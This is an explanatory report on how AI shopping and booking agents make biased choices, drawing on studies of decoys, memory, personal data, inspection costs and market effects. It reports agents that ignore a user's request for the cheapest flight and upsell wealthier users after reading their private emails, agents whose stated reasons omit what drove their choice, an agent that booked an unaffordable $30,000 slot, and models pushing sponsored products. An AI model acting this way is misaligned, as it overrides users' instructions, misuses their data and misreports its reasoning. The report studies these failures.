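If an agent's choices are merely noisy, taking a majority vote over several runs is a sensible fix. But if the agent alternates between choosing like a bargain hunter and choosing like a comfort seeker, the vote picks whichever pattern appears more often, which may not suit the user.

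### How much inconsistency costs

Inconsistency does little damage if it occurs mainly when options are almost equally good. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, make this argument with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into a ranking:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The gap is A's underlying strength minus B's. If the gap is 0.1, A should win 52% of the time, so a changed verdict is unsurprising. A changed verdict is strong evidence of a mistake when the gap is 3, because A should then win 95% of the time.

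Brocai and Becker had six small models compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts in a pair, every model changed its verdict more often if their ratings were close than if they were far apart. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano in 78%. Yet the rankings built from their verdicts matched the teachers' ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

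Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, consistency on distant pairs correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90), while consistency on close pairs correlated only weakly (0.25). Twelve combinations are too few to rule out a moderate link for close pairs, but the difference supports the argument.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in shopping choices. Cues about treats and routine purchases affected the model's choices most when it was undecided without them, and less as its initial preference grew stronger.

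The argument applies less well to an agent's final choice than to a full ranking. A ranking combines many comparisons, so random errors partly cancel out, but an agent may compare its last two hotels only once. Still, the search has already removed the poor options, so those two are often close in quality and a wrong pick usually does the user little harm.

Errors in stated prices can do harm even when they don't change the order of the options. In half of Ford and colleagues' hotel comparisons, the item and offer-pair queries disagreed by at least a quarter of the average price, after allowing for chance. These disagreements rarely changed which hotel won, but they could easily change whether an agent books at all, or how much it offers a seller who will negotiate.

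### How a third hotel can change the choice

The alternatives on the page can also affect a choice between two options, even if the agent never buys any of the others. Suppose a booking site offers these hotels:

| Hotel | Price per night | Guest rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | 7.0 |
| B | £150 | 9.0 |
| C | £160 | 8.5 |
| D | £200 | 9.5 |

A traveller who sees only options A and B faces a real trade-off. If the site adds option C, nobody should book it, because B is cheaper and has a better rating than C. But C can make B look like a good deal, and adding it often leads more people to choose B. This is called the attraction effect, and an option like C is called a decoy.

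If the site adds D instead, B becomes the middle option on both price and rating. People may then choose B because it avoids both extremes, a tendency called the compromise effect. A traveller who cares most about quality could still sensibly book D.

Both effects can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not reverse a preference between two others. For example, a traveller who prefers A to B should not switch to B because C has been added.

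A simple scoring rule can produce one effect without the other. Suppose an agent gives each hotel one point for every rival it beats on price and one for every rival it beats on rating. With only A and B on the page, each gets one point. When C appears, B has three points and A has two, so B wins. When D appears instead, all three hotels tie at two points. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves a similar result for a rule that uses ranks in this way.

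Some agents may choose roughly this way. In the ABxLab experiment described earlier, many models responded to which product had the better rating or price but hardly at all to the size of the difference. Such agents could be influenced by decoys, though the experiment did not include any.

Economists also use a stricter version of the principle, in which a new option must leave the odds between the existing ones unchanged. If an agent picks hotel A 60% of the time and hotel B 40%, and a new hotel takes 10% of bookings, A should fall to 54% and B to 36%. The logit formulas behind the ACES and PriceBench estimates assume this.

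The strict version is not always a good standard. Suppose an agent picks hotel A 60% of the time and hotel B 40%, and the site then lists B twice under slightly different names. The odds between A and each listing of B stay fixed only if A falls to 43% and each listing of B gets 29%. A sensible agent would keep A at 60% and split B's 40% between the two listings.

### Decoys and models that imitate people

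Some researchers test decoys on language models to see whether the models can stand in for human shoppers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. In one of their studies, 501 people and their twins chose printers, televisions and phone plans.

The people showed the attraction effect, but the twins did not. Neither group showed the expected compromise effect, and the twins chose the middle option less often when the extreme one was present. Overall, the twins chose the target product much more often than the people did, which may have left little room for a decoy to raise its share.

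The twins were meant to answer as particular people, so the study can't show whether an agent choosing on a user's behalf would be swayed by a decoy. A twin should reproduce the attraction effect if the person it simulates would show it, whereas an agent booking a hotel should ignore the decoy.

### Decoys and models that choose

Researchers have been testing models' own choices for several years. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted a 1982 consumer experiment in which a third brand is clearly worse than one of two others. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates and found an attraction effect in both, although an initial test with mechanical engineers found none in GPT-4. The compromise effect was strong in GPT-4 and weaker in GPT-3.5.

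Decoys can affect how a model rates an option, as well as which one it chooses, if it sees the options together. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, had people and models rate the credibility of web pages about COVID-19 treatments. Larger and newer models were better at telling good information from bad, but they were also more likely to rate a false page higher when a more blatantly false one appeared with it. The effect occurred across more topics and conditions in models than in people.

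All of these models are old. The most careful recent test is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), which made almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option on a list. In the main task, Jev had to match a customer's message to the right category, such as a type of banking question. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and measured how adding an option changed the odds of the correct answer against its strongest rival.

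Every kind of added option changed those odds. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically shifted them by a factor of about 1.2, up or down. An option similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and raised the odds of the correct one by about 10%. The attraction effect would have made the wrong answer more popular instead. But category names have no price or rating, so none of them can be worse than another on every count, as hotel C is. This result is therefore weak evidence of what a real decoy would do on a booking site.

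Jev handled duplicates fairly sensibly. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct answer's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. With fixed odds, it would have fallen to about 49%.

Adding one option hardly changed overall accuracy, but long lists shifted the odds between the same two answers much more than one extra option did. With 255 options, mostly from unrelated subjects, those odds typically shifted by a factor of 2.8, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Accuracy at 255 options fell by only 1.5 points when the researchers used all of the task's own categories before adding unrelated ones.

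Rajput and colleagues then replaced the list with a separate yes/no question about each option. This removed almost all of the other options' influence. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from the list. The gap widened as the number of options grew, and with 128 options the yes/no method was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the list. Seeing the alternatives may help a model notice the details that separate similar answers.

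## What the agent knows about the user

An agent's context can include facts about the user as well as about the options. People connect their inboxes, calendars and purchase histories to agents so that they don't have to repeat the same details every time, and much of what an agent learns this way is useful. A traveller's bad knee, for example, is a good reason to book an aisle seat. But the same inbox holds tax letters and pay slips, and an agent that reads them may recommend a more expensive flight to a user who never mentioned money.

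### How a tax letter reaches a flight search

Personal data reaches the model as text. A company can include a profile of the user in the model's instructions, so the model reads it before every request. The company can also give the agent tools to look up one fact at a time, such as the user's employer, or to open emails. With these tools, the agent chooses what to read, and it may read more than the task requires.

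Memories of past sessions usually arrive through a search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe the standard method. Software turns the request and every stored memory into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scores each memory:

similarity = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

Here q is the vector for the request and v is the vector for the memory. The score is highest when the two point in the same direction. The software then adds the few best-scoring memories to the prompt. A high score means that two texts are about similar things, not that the memory is a good reason for a decision. A search for a flight to a job interview could bring up a note that the user once took a 5 a.m. flight to save £20 on a beach holiday. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes the resulting error as treating an old memory as the user's default goal, when it is only one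 piece of context.

Storage can make this worse. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that memory software often drops the context in which a user expressed a preference, so a remark about holidays becomes a general rule. They wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent does a professional task while holding irrelevant memories of the user's private life, such as a habit of always picking the cheapest option. Across eight models, these memories shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for mundane memories. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers refined the scenarios to shift the settings as much as possible. Some of the effect came from vocabulary that the memories shared with the tasks. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained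 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

### Thirty-two users with the same request

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal data changes an agent's recommendations when the request stays the same. The researchers, from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differ in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these five attributes has two levels, and every combination occurs once, so each of the 16 wealthy users has a counterpart in financial trouble who matches in the other four attributes.

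The agents searched three catalogues of 200 options each: flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans ($85 to $1,350 a month) and doctoral programmes in computer science. They recommended five options per request. Some requests were neutral, while others were for the cheapest option, the best quality or something within a strict limit, such as a flight under $200. The researchers also varied how the agents could learn about the user. In total they ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models.

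They measured steering as a gap in average prices:

gap = mean price recommended to the 16 wealthy users − mean price recommended to the 16 poorer users

Prices never changed, so an agent could widen the gap only by recommending different options. The table shows the gaps, averaged over all four kinds of request, when agents could look up the whole profile. A dash means too few trials were valid, mostly because the model invented options.

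| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
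| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with enough valid trials, by margins too large to be due to chance. More capable models were not reliably less biased, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall. Qwen3.5-2B's gaps were small, probably because it looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% and still hardly changed its flight recommendations, so an agent can read about a user's finances without letting them affect what it recommends.

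### When a dearer recommendation is reasonable

When a user asks only for a flight, the agent has to guess how much they want to spend, and their wealth is some evidence of that. The wealthy users also got benefits for the extra money, such as direct flights, better cabins and insurance with lower deductibles. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a blog post about a different study, argues that an agent may be right to expect a richer traveller to pay more for a better airline. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the neutral case is ambiguous. They did not measure satisfaction, and their users were invented, so the results cannot show whether the more expensive flights were better choices.

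The researchers see a warning sign in how lopsided the effect was. Compared with runs in which the agents had no information about the user, personal data raised the average price of flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poorer ones. For insurance, the average price rose by $172 for wealthy users and fell by $14 for poorer ones. With neutral requests, wealthy users' recommendations rose by 35.9 percentile points in the catalogue's price ranking, while poorer users' fell by 2.4, a drop that could be due to chance.

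Some of this may have an innocent explanation. If agents already recommend fairly cheap options to users they know nothing about, they have little room to go lower for someone short of money. The pattern also reversed for doctoral programmes, where personal data changed poorer users' recommendations more than wealthy users'.

Wealth is a poor guide to what someone wants from a particular trip, and many rich people fly economy on short routes. The user's own past choices are better evidence. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to play shoppers with given profiles and decide whether an agent should buy an item, ask first or leave it. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's decisions predicted the rest of them with a median score of 0.79 out of 1. But what it learned from clothes did not carry over to hotels, or the reverse. If people's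 decisions about clothes are such a weak guide to their decisions about hotels, their wealth is unlikely to show which flight they want.

Priyanshu and colleagues also object on privacy grounds, even where the user ends up happier. Someone who shares an inbox to get help with email has not agreed to let it set a flight budget. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives a blunter example, a hotel recommendation that inappropriately mentions the user's past interest in facial surgery. These objections to how an agent uses private information hold whether or not its choice is biased. When the request is neutral, the choice is biased only if the agent gives wealth more weight than it has in predicting what the user would choose, and nobody has yet measured that for flights or insurance.

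### When the user asks for the cheapest

If a user asks for the cheapest flight, their wealth is irrelevant. Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the researchers, says in Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* that "knowing I can afford more should not change that goal".

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The five cheapest flights in the catalogue cannot average more than $128, so the flights it recommended to wealthy users averaged at least $208 more than necessary. The gap was larger than the model's average gap across all requests. GPT-5 had a gap of $21 and Claude Opus 4.8 a gap of $20.

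Claude Opus 4.8 therefore came close to obeying the instruction, despite having the largest flight gap overall. Its $198 gap is an average over four kinds of request. If the $20 comes from the same trials, and the price limit left almost no gap, then the gaps for the neutral and quality requests must have averaged nearly $390. Most of its steering happened on requests where a more expensive flight might be defensible, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted a clear instruction.

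The models rarely told wealthy users that they had considered anything besides cost. In one trial, a user wanted the most affordable fare, and the catalogue had a $91 ticket, but the agent found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class seat. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can comfortably afford.

A numeric limit is harder to reinterpret, and when users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell close to zero in most of the capable models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still had one. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because flights priced between $91 and $200 cannot produce a gap of more than $109. Ordinary software can also check a hard cap before the user sees anything. But a $199 flight satisfies the cap without being the cheapest, and users need a rough idea of prices to choose a useful cap.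 The researchers knew the whole catalogue and set their cap so that a quarter of the flights fell below it.

### Hiding data from the agent

Users or companies could instead stop the agent from reading some of the data. The researchers hid one part of the profile at a time. They also replaced the profile with an inbox of ten emails and limited how many the agent could open. The table shows the flight gap in seven of the models.

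| Model | Full profile | Finances hidden | Job hidden | Two emails | Whole inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $248 | $59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $175 | $91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $1 | $220 | $220 | $55 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $10 | $170 | $80 | $87 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $68 | $23 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $149 | $41 |
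| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $9 | $69 | $15 | $8 |

Hiding the user's finances almost eliminated the gap, but the experiment's design made that result nearly inevitable. Each wealthy user has a counterpart with the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood, so the agent sees identical profiles once the finances are hidden. Outside the experiment, executives are usually richer than hourly workers, and an agent could still base its choices on job title or postcode. Priyanshu and colleagues warn that other data can stand in for wealth, but their comparison of matched users cannot show this when the finances are hidden.

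The leftover gaps reach $17 even though the agent had no financial information, which shows how large the noise can be. The gaps of $20 and $21 that Opus and GPT-5 showed with "find the cheapest" are not much larger, so they are weak evidence of steering.

Hiding other parts of the profile helped little and sometimes backfired. When the job was hidden, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose by 12%, from $284 to $317. The researchers suspect that the agents put more weight on the financial information that remained. Half of the wealthy users had hourly or entry-level jobs, which would have made them look less wealthy when the job was visible. Jobs and wealth tend to match more closely in a real population, so hiding the job might not widen the gap in the same way there.

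Limiting how many emails an agent can open can backfire for a similar reason, and it gives little protection if the agent can choose the financial ones. Each inbox had two emails on each of five subjects. The subject lines were identical for rich and poor users, but "Your Annual Tax Filing" listed $847,000 in capital gains for a rich user and $31,400 in wages for a poor one. When agents saw only the subject lines, no model showed a clear gap between rich and poor users. When they could open two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial ones first in 97% of trials, so it learned only about the user's money. Opening more emails would often reveal conflicting signs, such as a shift schedule in a rich user's inbox.

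A more selective filter would admit only data relevant to the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues built a filter that checks each retrieved memory against the request before the model sees it. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the rate at which memories affected unrelated tasks from 27.0% to 3.5%. Dabas and colleagues found that relevance filters only partly prevented the drift in scenarios they had designed to be difficult.

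### Real products and real sellers

The users in *Et Tu, Brute?* were clearly either rich or struggling financially. Most people are somewhere in between, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary use. Each trial was also a single request with neutral background instructions, while a company selling an agent can tell it not to profile users. OpenAI told Bloomberg that the version of ChatGPT tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. Anthropic and Google did not respond.

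Other researchers have found wealth effects when a model is also given a commercial incentive. A team from Princeton and the University of Washington told 23 models to guide users towards sponsored airlines, whose flights cost at least $1,200 while others cost under $700. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the rest, View from the Wing reports. Ryan Liu, one of the researchers, told Yashee in *As chatbots serve ads, what is the conflict between users and AI companies?* that in one setting Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored product to 74% of high-income users and 27% of low-income ones. A few models and settings showed the opposite. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) also found that raising a user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by 78 to 80 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model,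 while raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most seven points.

Sellers may respond to the same clues. Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that a seller can infer what a buyer would pay from how the buyer's agent describes them, even if the agent never discloses a budget. If an agent explains that its user needs to reach a board meeting, sellers could then quote higher prices for every option it compares.

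## How biased choices add up over a task and across a market

Most experiments on biased agents measure one choice at a time. But an agent that books a trip makes several choices in a row, and each one limits the options for the next. The same biases also affect the orders the model handles for every other user.

### Errors early in a task

Suppose an agent has to interpret a hotel request, write a search, decide which listings to open and compare the hotels it has opened. If each step keeps the best hotel 90% of the time, the agent books it only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). An agent that goes back and checks its work could do better. A bias that acts at several steps can also multiply. If being listed first makes a hotel 1.5 times as likely to be opened and, once opened, 1.5 times as likely to be chosen, it gets 2.25 times as many bookings as an equally good hotel further down.

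If an agent never looks up a relevant fact, a careful comparison at the end cannot make up for it. Wadi and Ma, who studied how agents respond to list rank, also built Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where an agent must request each piece of product information separately. Market Business News describes an experiment in which eight models chose between coffee products. The goal either specified the lowest price per weight or was worded more vaguely, and each request for information was either free or cost a simulated $10. The table shows how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price.

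| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, the models often skipped the package weight and the cents. Without the weight, an agent can't work out a unit price. A 250 g bag at $6 looks cheaper than a 1 kg bag at $16, but it costs $24 a kilogram instead of $16. Shops don't normally list dollars and cents separately, so the researchers repeated part of the test with the price in one field, and the models still sometimes skipped the weight.

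The fall from 89% to 29% is partly justified, because a high cost is a good reason to inspect less. If checking the weights has a 50% chance of saving the user $4, the check is worth $2 on average, so it makes sense to pay 10 cents for it but not $10. The effect of the goal's wording is more worrying. It made a difference of five percentage points when inspection was free and 54 points when it was costly. Some users who ask vaguely for a good deal want the lowest unit price as much as those who ask for it explicitly, and they would lose out.

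Agents don't pay a fee to read a product label, but opening more pages already takes time and computing power. They may later have to pay for the information too. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes markets in which agents buy verified product information, with a separate price for each fact. An agent would have to estimate what a fact was worth before seeing it, and stop buying once it expected the next one to be worth less than its price.

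*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) illustrates how much harm one missing fact can do. When researchers removed one lookup tool that each retail task required, but left the agent every tool for taking action, its success rate fell from 67% to 24%. The agent also made fewer tool calls, 5.0 per task instead of 6.6, so a company tracking only costs would have seen an improvement. More lookups don't always help, however. With one method of selecting tools, failed runs used slightly more calls than successful ones, which suggests that the choice of facts matters more than their number.

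### Defending an earlier choice

An agent could recover from an early mistake if it reviewed its own decision fairly. People often don't, because they tend to remember and describe an option more favourably once they have chosen it. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for the same bias in language models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*.

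In the first experiment, 17 models chose one option from each of five pairs. Each option had ten features, such as very comfortable seats or an unidentified rattling sound. The models then matched features to options. All the information was still in the conversation, but even so, most models were more likely to attribute a good feature to the option they had chosen. OpenAI's models also tended to attribute bad features to it, which looks more like a general tendency to link features with the chosen option than a defence of the choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias, and larger models in a family usually showed less than smaller ones.

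A second experiment removed the recall task. A model chose between two job candidates, each with three good traits, three bad ones and three neutral ones, all assigned at random. An evaluating model was then told which candidate had been chosen and interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). On average, all 19 models in this experiment interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively, while most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or positively.

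The researchers also added two words to the evaluator's prompt, and gave the basic task to 284 people, most with university degrees. The table shows the average scores.

| | Chosen candidate | Rejected candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told that the candidate "was chosen" | 2.30 | −1.60 | 3.90 |
| Model told that the candidate "was chosen by you" | 3.50 | −2.30 | 5.80 |
| People | 2.11 | −2.17 | 4.28 |

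Zhuang and colleagues conclude that many models are less biased than people, but the people were judging their own choices. The "by you" wording is therefore the fairer comparison, and with it the models' gap was wider than the human one. The effect of adding "by you" is less certain than it looks, because the reported tests compare the chosen and rejected candidates under each wording and don't compare the two wordings directly. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

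A shopping agent is usually in the "by you" position because its session record shows that it made the shortlist. When it reviews that shortlist, it could treat "lively neighbourhood" as an attraction of the hotel it picked but as a warning about noise at the one it dropped. If so, a second review by the same agent would increase confidence in the choice while providing little new evidence for it.

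An agent's explanation can also leave out what caused its choice. In its tests with Shopify's catalogue, Search Engine Journal moved one mineral sunscreen from first to last in a list of 20 products. All three Claude models almost stopped picking it, but none of their stated reasons mentioned its position.

Models sometimes explain a mistake as if it were a deliberate choice. In the ACES tests where listings were identical except for price or rating, models sometimes noticed the better listing but rejected it because they preferred the "standard" price, even though paying that price for the same product gained nothing. In the Christmas shopping test described earlier (Search Engine Journal, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*), models often bought deals they had called suspicious.

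A user can check the facts in an agent's explanation, such as whether a room is refundable, but cannot judge the choice without seeing the hotels the agent rejected.

### Why a shared bias does not average out

Suppose 1,000 people each need a kettle, and two models sell at the same price. Kettle A suits 500 of the people better, and kettle B suits the other 500. Anyone who gets the wrong kettle loses £10 in value.

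In the first case, people choose for themselves, and each has a separate 20% chance of choosing wrongly. In the second, one model buys for everyone and tilts towards A. It never makes a mistake for people who should have A, but it buys A for 40% of the people who should have B. On average, the results are:

| | Independent errors | One model that tilts towards A |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kettles bought | 200 | 200 |
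| Total loss to buyers | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Sales of A | 500 | 700 |
| Sales of B | 500 | 300 |

Buyers lose the same amount in both cases, because one person's mistake does not compensate another for theirs, but the effect on sellers differs. Independent errors move about 100 sales from each kettle to the other, and A would sell between about 475 and 525 in 95% of repetitions. With the model, A would sell between about 680 and 720.

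The same point holds for the amount by which buyers misjudge a product:

average error = b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Here b is the error that every purchase shares, and each e is a separate error, equally likely to be positive or negative. If the separate errors have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ = £10 and 1,000 purchases, that is about 32p. But if A is overvalued by £2 in every purchase, that £2 error remains in the average even after a million purchases.

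A lasting bias toward kettle A gives sellers the wrong incentives, which can increase the loss to buyers. A's maker can raise its price a little and keep many of its extra sales. B's maker can improve its kettle and still lose customers to A, unless the improvement is large enough to overcome the bias.

The contrast is less sharp in real markets because people's errors are not independent either. Many shoppers look at the same list and favour the top of it. A shared bias also doesn't always favour the same product. If a model prefers whatever comes first and each user sees the kettles in random order, A benefits in half the purchases and B in the other half. Buyers still lose, but the sellers' shares even out. A preference for one brand, or for the product with the most reviews, does not even out because it favours the same product whatever the order.

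### Concentrated demand and model updates

The ACES researchers measured how concentrated purchases were by having each model shop 1,000 times in each product category, with the products in a new random order each time. The models often bought a few favourites and ignored other products entirely. Because the order kept changing, position on the page cannot explain why the models preferred those products.

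Concentration alone does not prove bias. The prompt asked for a product that would suit a typical person, and if one product is clearly best for that person, every good agent should buy it. That explanation is less plausible when each model chooses consistently but different models choose different products.

In each of the six product searches in Search Engine Journal's Shopify test, two of the three Claude models shared a favourite and the third preferred something else. In three of those searches, the third model's favourite also came from a different shop.

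The search for a water bottle shows how much a seller could gain or lose. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 both favoured the bottle with the doubtful review count, from the brand nobl, and Sonnet chose it 39 times out of 50. Opus 5 picked an Owala bottle all 50 times. If every agent switched from Sonnet to Opus, nobl's share of these orders would fall from 78% to zero, even though the bottles, prices and shoppers' requests stayed the same.

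Shopify's ranking explained little of this. The product at the top of the list won 8% of Haiku's picks, none of Sonnet's and 20% of Opus's, compared with 5% expected from random choice among 20 products. But order mattered in some searches. Search Engine Journal also reversed the results of eight skincare searches, moving the top product in each to the bottom. Haiku's picks of those products fell from 28 out of 80 to 11. Sonnet's fell from 15 to 11, which could easily be chance. Large changes occurred in only two of the eight searches, so an average would hide how much order affected a few products.

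All three models come from one company, and the bare requests left them unusually free to follow their own preferences.

A company can also change its model without changing the name that users see. Google did this with a Gemini 2.5 Flash update that moved the model's preference in ACES from the bottom row to the top. According to the fitted formula, the updated version would make about 58% of its purchases from the top row if all the products were identical. A seller in the bottom row could have lost sales even though its listing and its competitors stayed the same. In the kettle example, an update that reversed the bias would cut A's sales from 700 to 300. Sellers and researchers would have to retest after each update to detect such a change.

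### When platforms and sellers both exploit a bias

Sellers and shopping sites can profit from a model's biases without understanding them, by trying different listings or rankings and keeping whatever raises their income. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates what happens when both do this at once. "Vertical" means that the parties are at different levels of the market, and "tacit" means that they have no agreement. Laws against collusion usually require evidence of coordination, so they may not cover this case.

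The simulated market has one platform, six sellers and one AI agent that buys for everybody. The sellers' products range in quality from 0.20 to 0.90. In each round, the players have these options:

- the platform decides how much sellers' payments count in its ranking, which products get badges and whether to show a decoy
- each seller decides how aggressively to optimise its description and how much to pay for a better position

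The agent follows a fixed rule, which gives each product a score:

score = α × quality − β × price + bias

α and β set how much weight the agent gives to quality and price. The bias term adds points for a high position, the last position, a badge, an optimised description or a decoy. Optimised descriptions have more effect in visible positions. The agent then turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the ACES study.

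The platform and sellers learn by Q-learning, a form of trial and error in which each player estimates the reward from each action and updates the estimates after each round. They do not communicate or observe each other's strategies. Affonso ran the market 100 times, for 20,000 rounds each time, and measured consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, over the last 40% of rounds.

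| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Consumer surplus fell by 37.1% when everyone learned. The sum of the two separate effects would have been a 17.4% fall, so combining them caused an extra loss of 19.7 percentage points.

Sellers acting alone helped consumers in the simulation because better products earn higher profit margins, which let their sellers spend more on descriptions. While the platform ranks by quality, those descriptions steer the agent towards products that were already good. Once sellers can pay for a higher ranking, the seller of a poor product can buy a visible position and use the description to attract the agent. With paid ranking, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

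Affonso describes the platform's ranking as a switch that makes sellers' tactics either helpful or harmful. When the platform gave payments a fixed weight of up to 67%, sellers' learning raised consumer surplus by 7% to 9%. At 100%, it reduced consumer surplus by 69.2%. But Affonso tested no weights between 67% and 100%, so the harm could begin anywhere in that range and might grow gradually.

Position bias caused most of the loss, reducing consumer surplus by 29.4% even with the other biases turned off. The inputs made this result likely, because the simulation follows ACES in giving position effects eight to ten times the size of the variation in quality and price. Affonso nevertheless presents it as a finding that emerged from the simulation. The ACES models did not use the extended reasoning that reduced position effects in Wadi and Ma's study, so the same simulation with current agents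 might produce a smaller loss.

The simulated market also lacks some forces that could limit the harm. There is only one platform, so buyers cannot shop elsewhere, and the company behind the agent never corrects the agent's biases. Affonso ran 82 variations, including different learning methods, and the effect disappeared only when the agent had no biases. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one technical setting, but it cannot show that real markets work the same way.

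All of these losses are simulated. The 37.1% is a fall in a score, not a measured loss of money, and a formula made the purchases instead of a language model. In separate experiments with real models, researchers have observed position bias and found that sellers can win extra sales by rewriting their descriptions. The simulation offers a plausible explanation of how these effects could reinforce each other, but Affonso did not observe this among sellers on a real platform.

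### Losses to real users

There is very little evidence about what biased agents have cost real customers. Most of the related evidence is about other kinds of error, or covers prices without following a purchase.

Anthropic's Project Deal came closer than most studies to a real market. Agents bought and sold goods for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss* reports that the agents agreed 186 deals and that participants rated their deals four out of seven on average. One participant ended up with exactly the same snowboard they had owned at the start. These results suggest mediocre shopping, but there was no comparison group, so they don't show whether people would have made better deals themselves or whether any bias was responsible.

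Realtid also repeats a story from Andrew Lee, founder of the automation company Tasklet, about a customer whose agent booked a $30,000 speaking slot in Davos that the customer could not afford. The loss is serious if the booking was binding, but this is a single anecdote. The lack of a budget limit and of a request for approval are more likely causes than bias, and an unbiased agent could have made the same mistake.

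Researchers at Product Rise ran the same searches in Google's AI Mode and in ordinary Google Search, in the United States and Britain. Products that appeared in both were priced 21.6% higher on average in AI Mode, according to Digital Trends' *Google’s AI Mode shows the same products at higher prices*. Across all products, the median price was $149 in AI Mode and $100 in ordinary search. Google told Futurism that it had not verified the study and that both services use the same product data.

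The 21.6% figure covers a small part of the results, because only 1.28% of the products in ordinary search also appeared in AI Mode for the same query. The main seller differed nearly half the time, so some of the higher prices may have come with faster delivery or better terms. The comparison also uses displayed prices rather than what people paid. It is a reason to check prices elsewhere, but it does not show that the model's judgement is biased.

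The stronger experiments on steering use invented customers. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports that in a Princeton and University of Washington test, which involved no real purchases, 15 of 23 models favoured the more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases.

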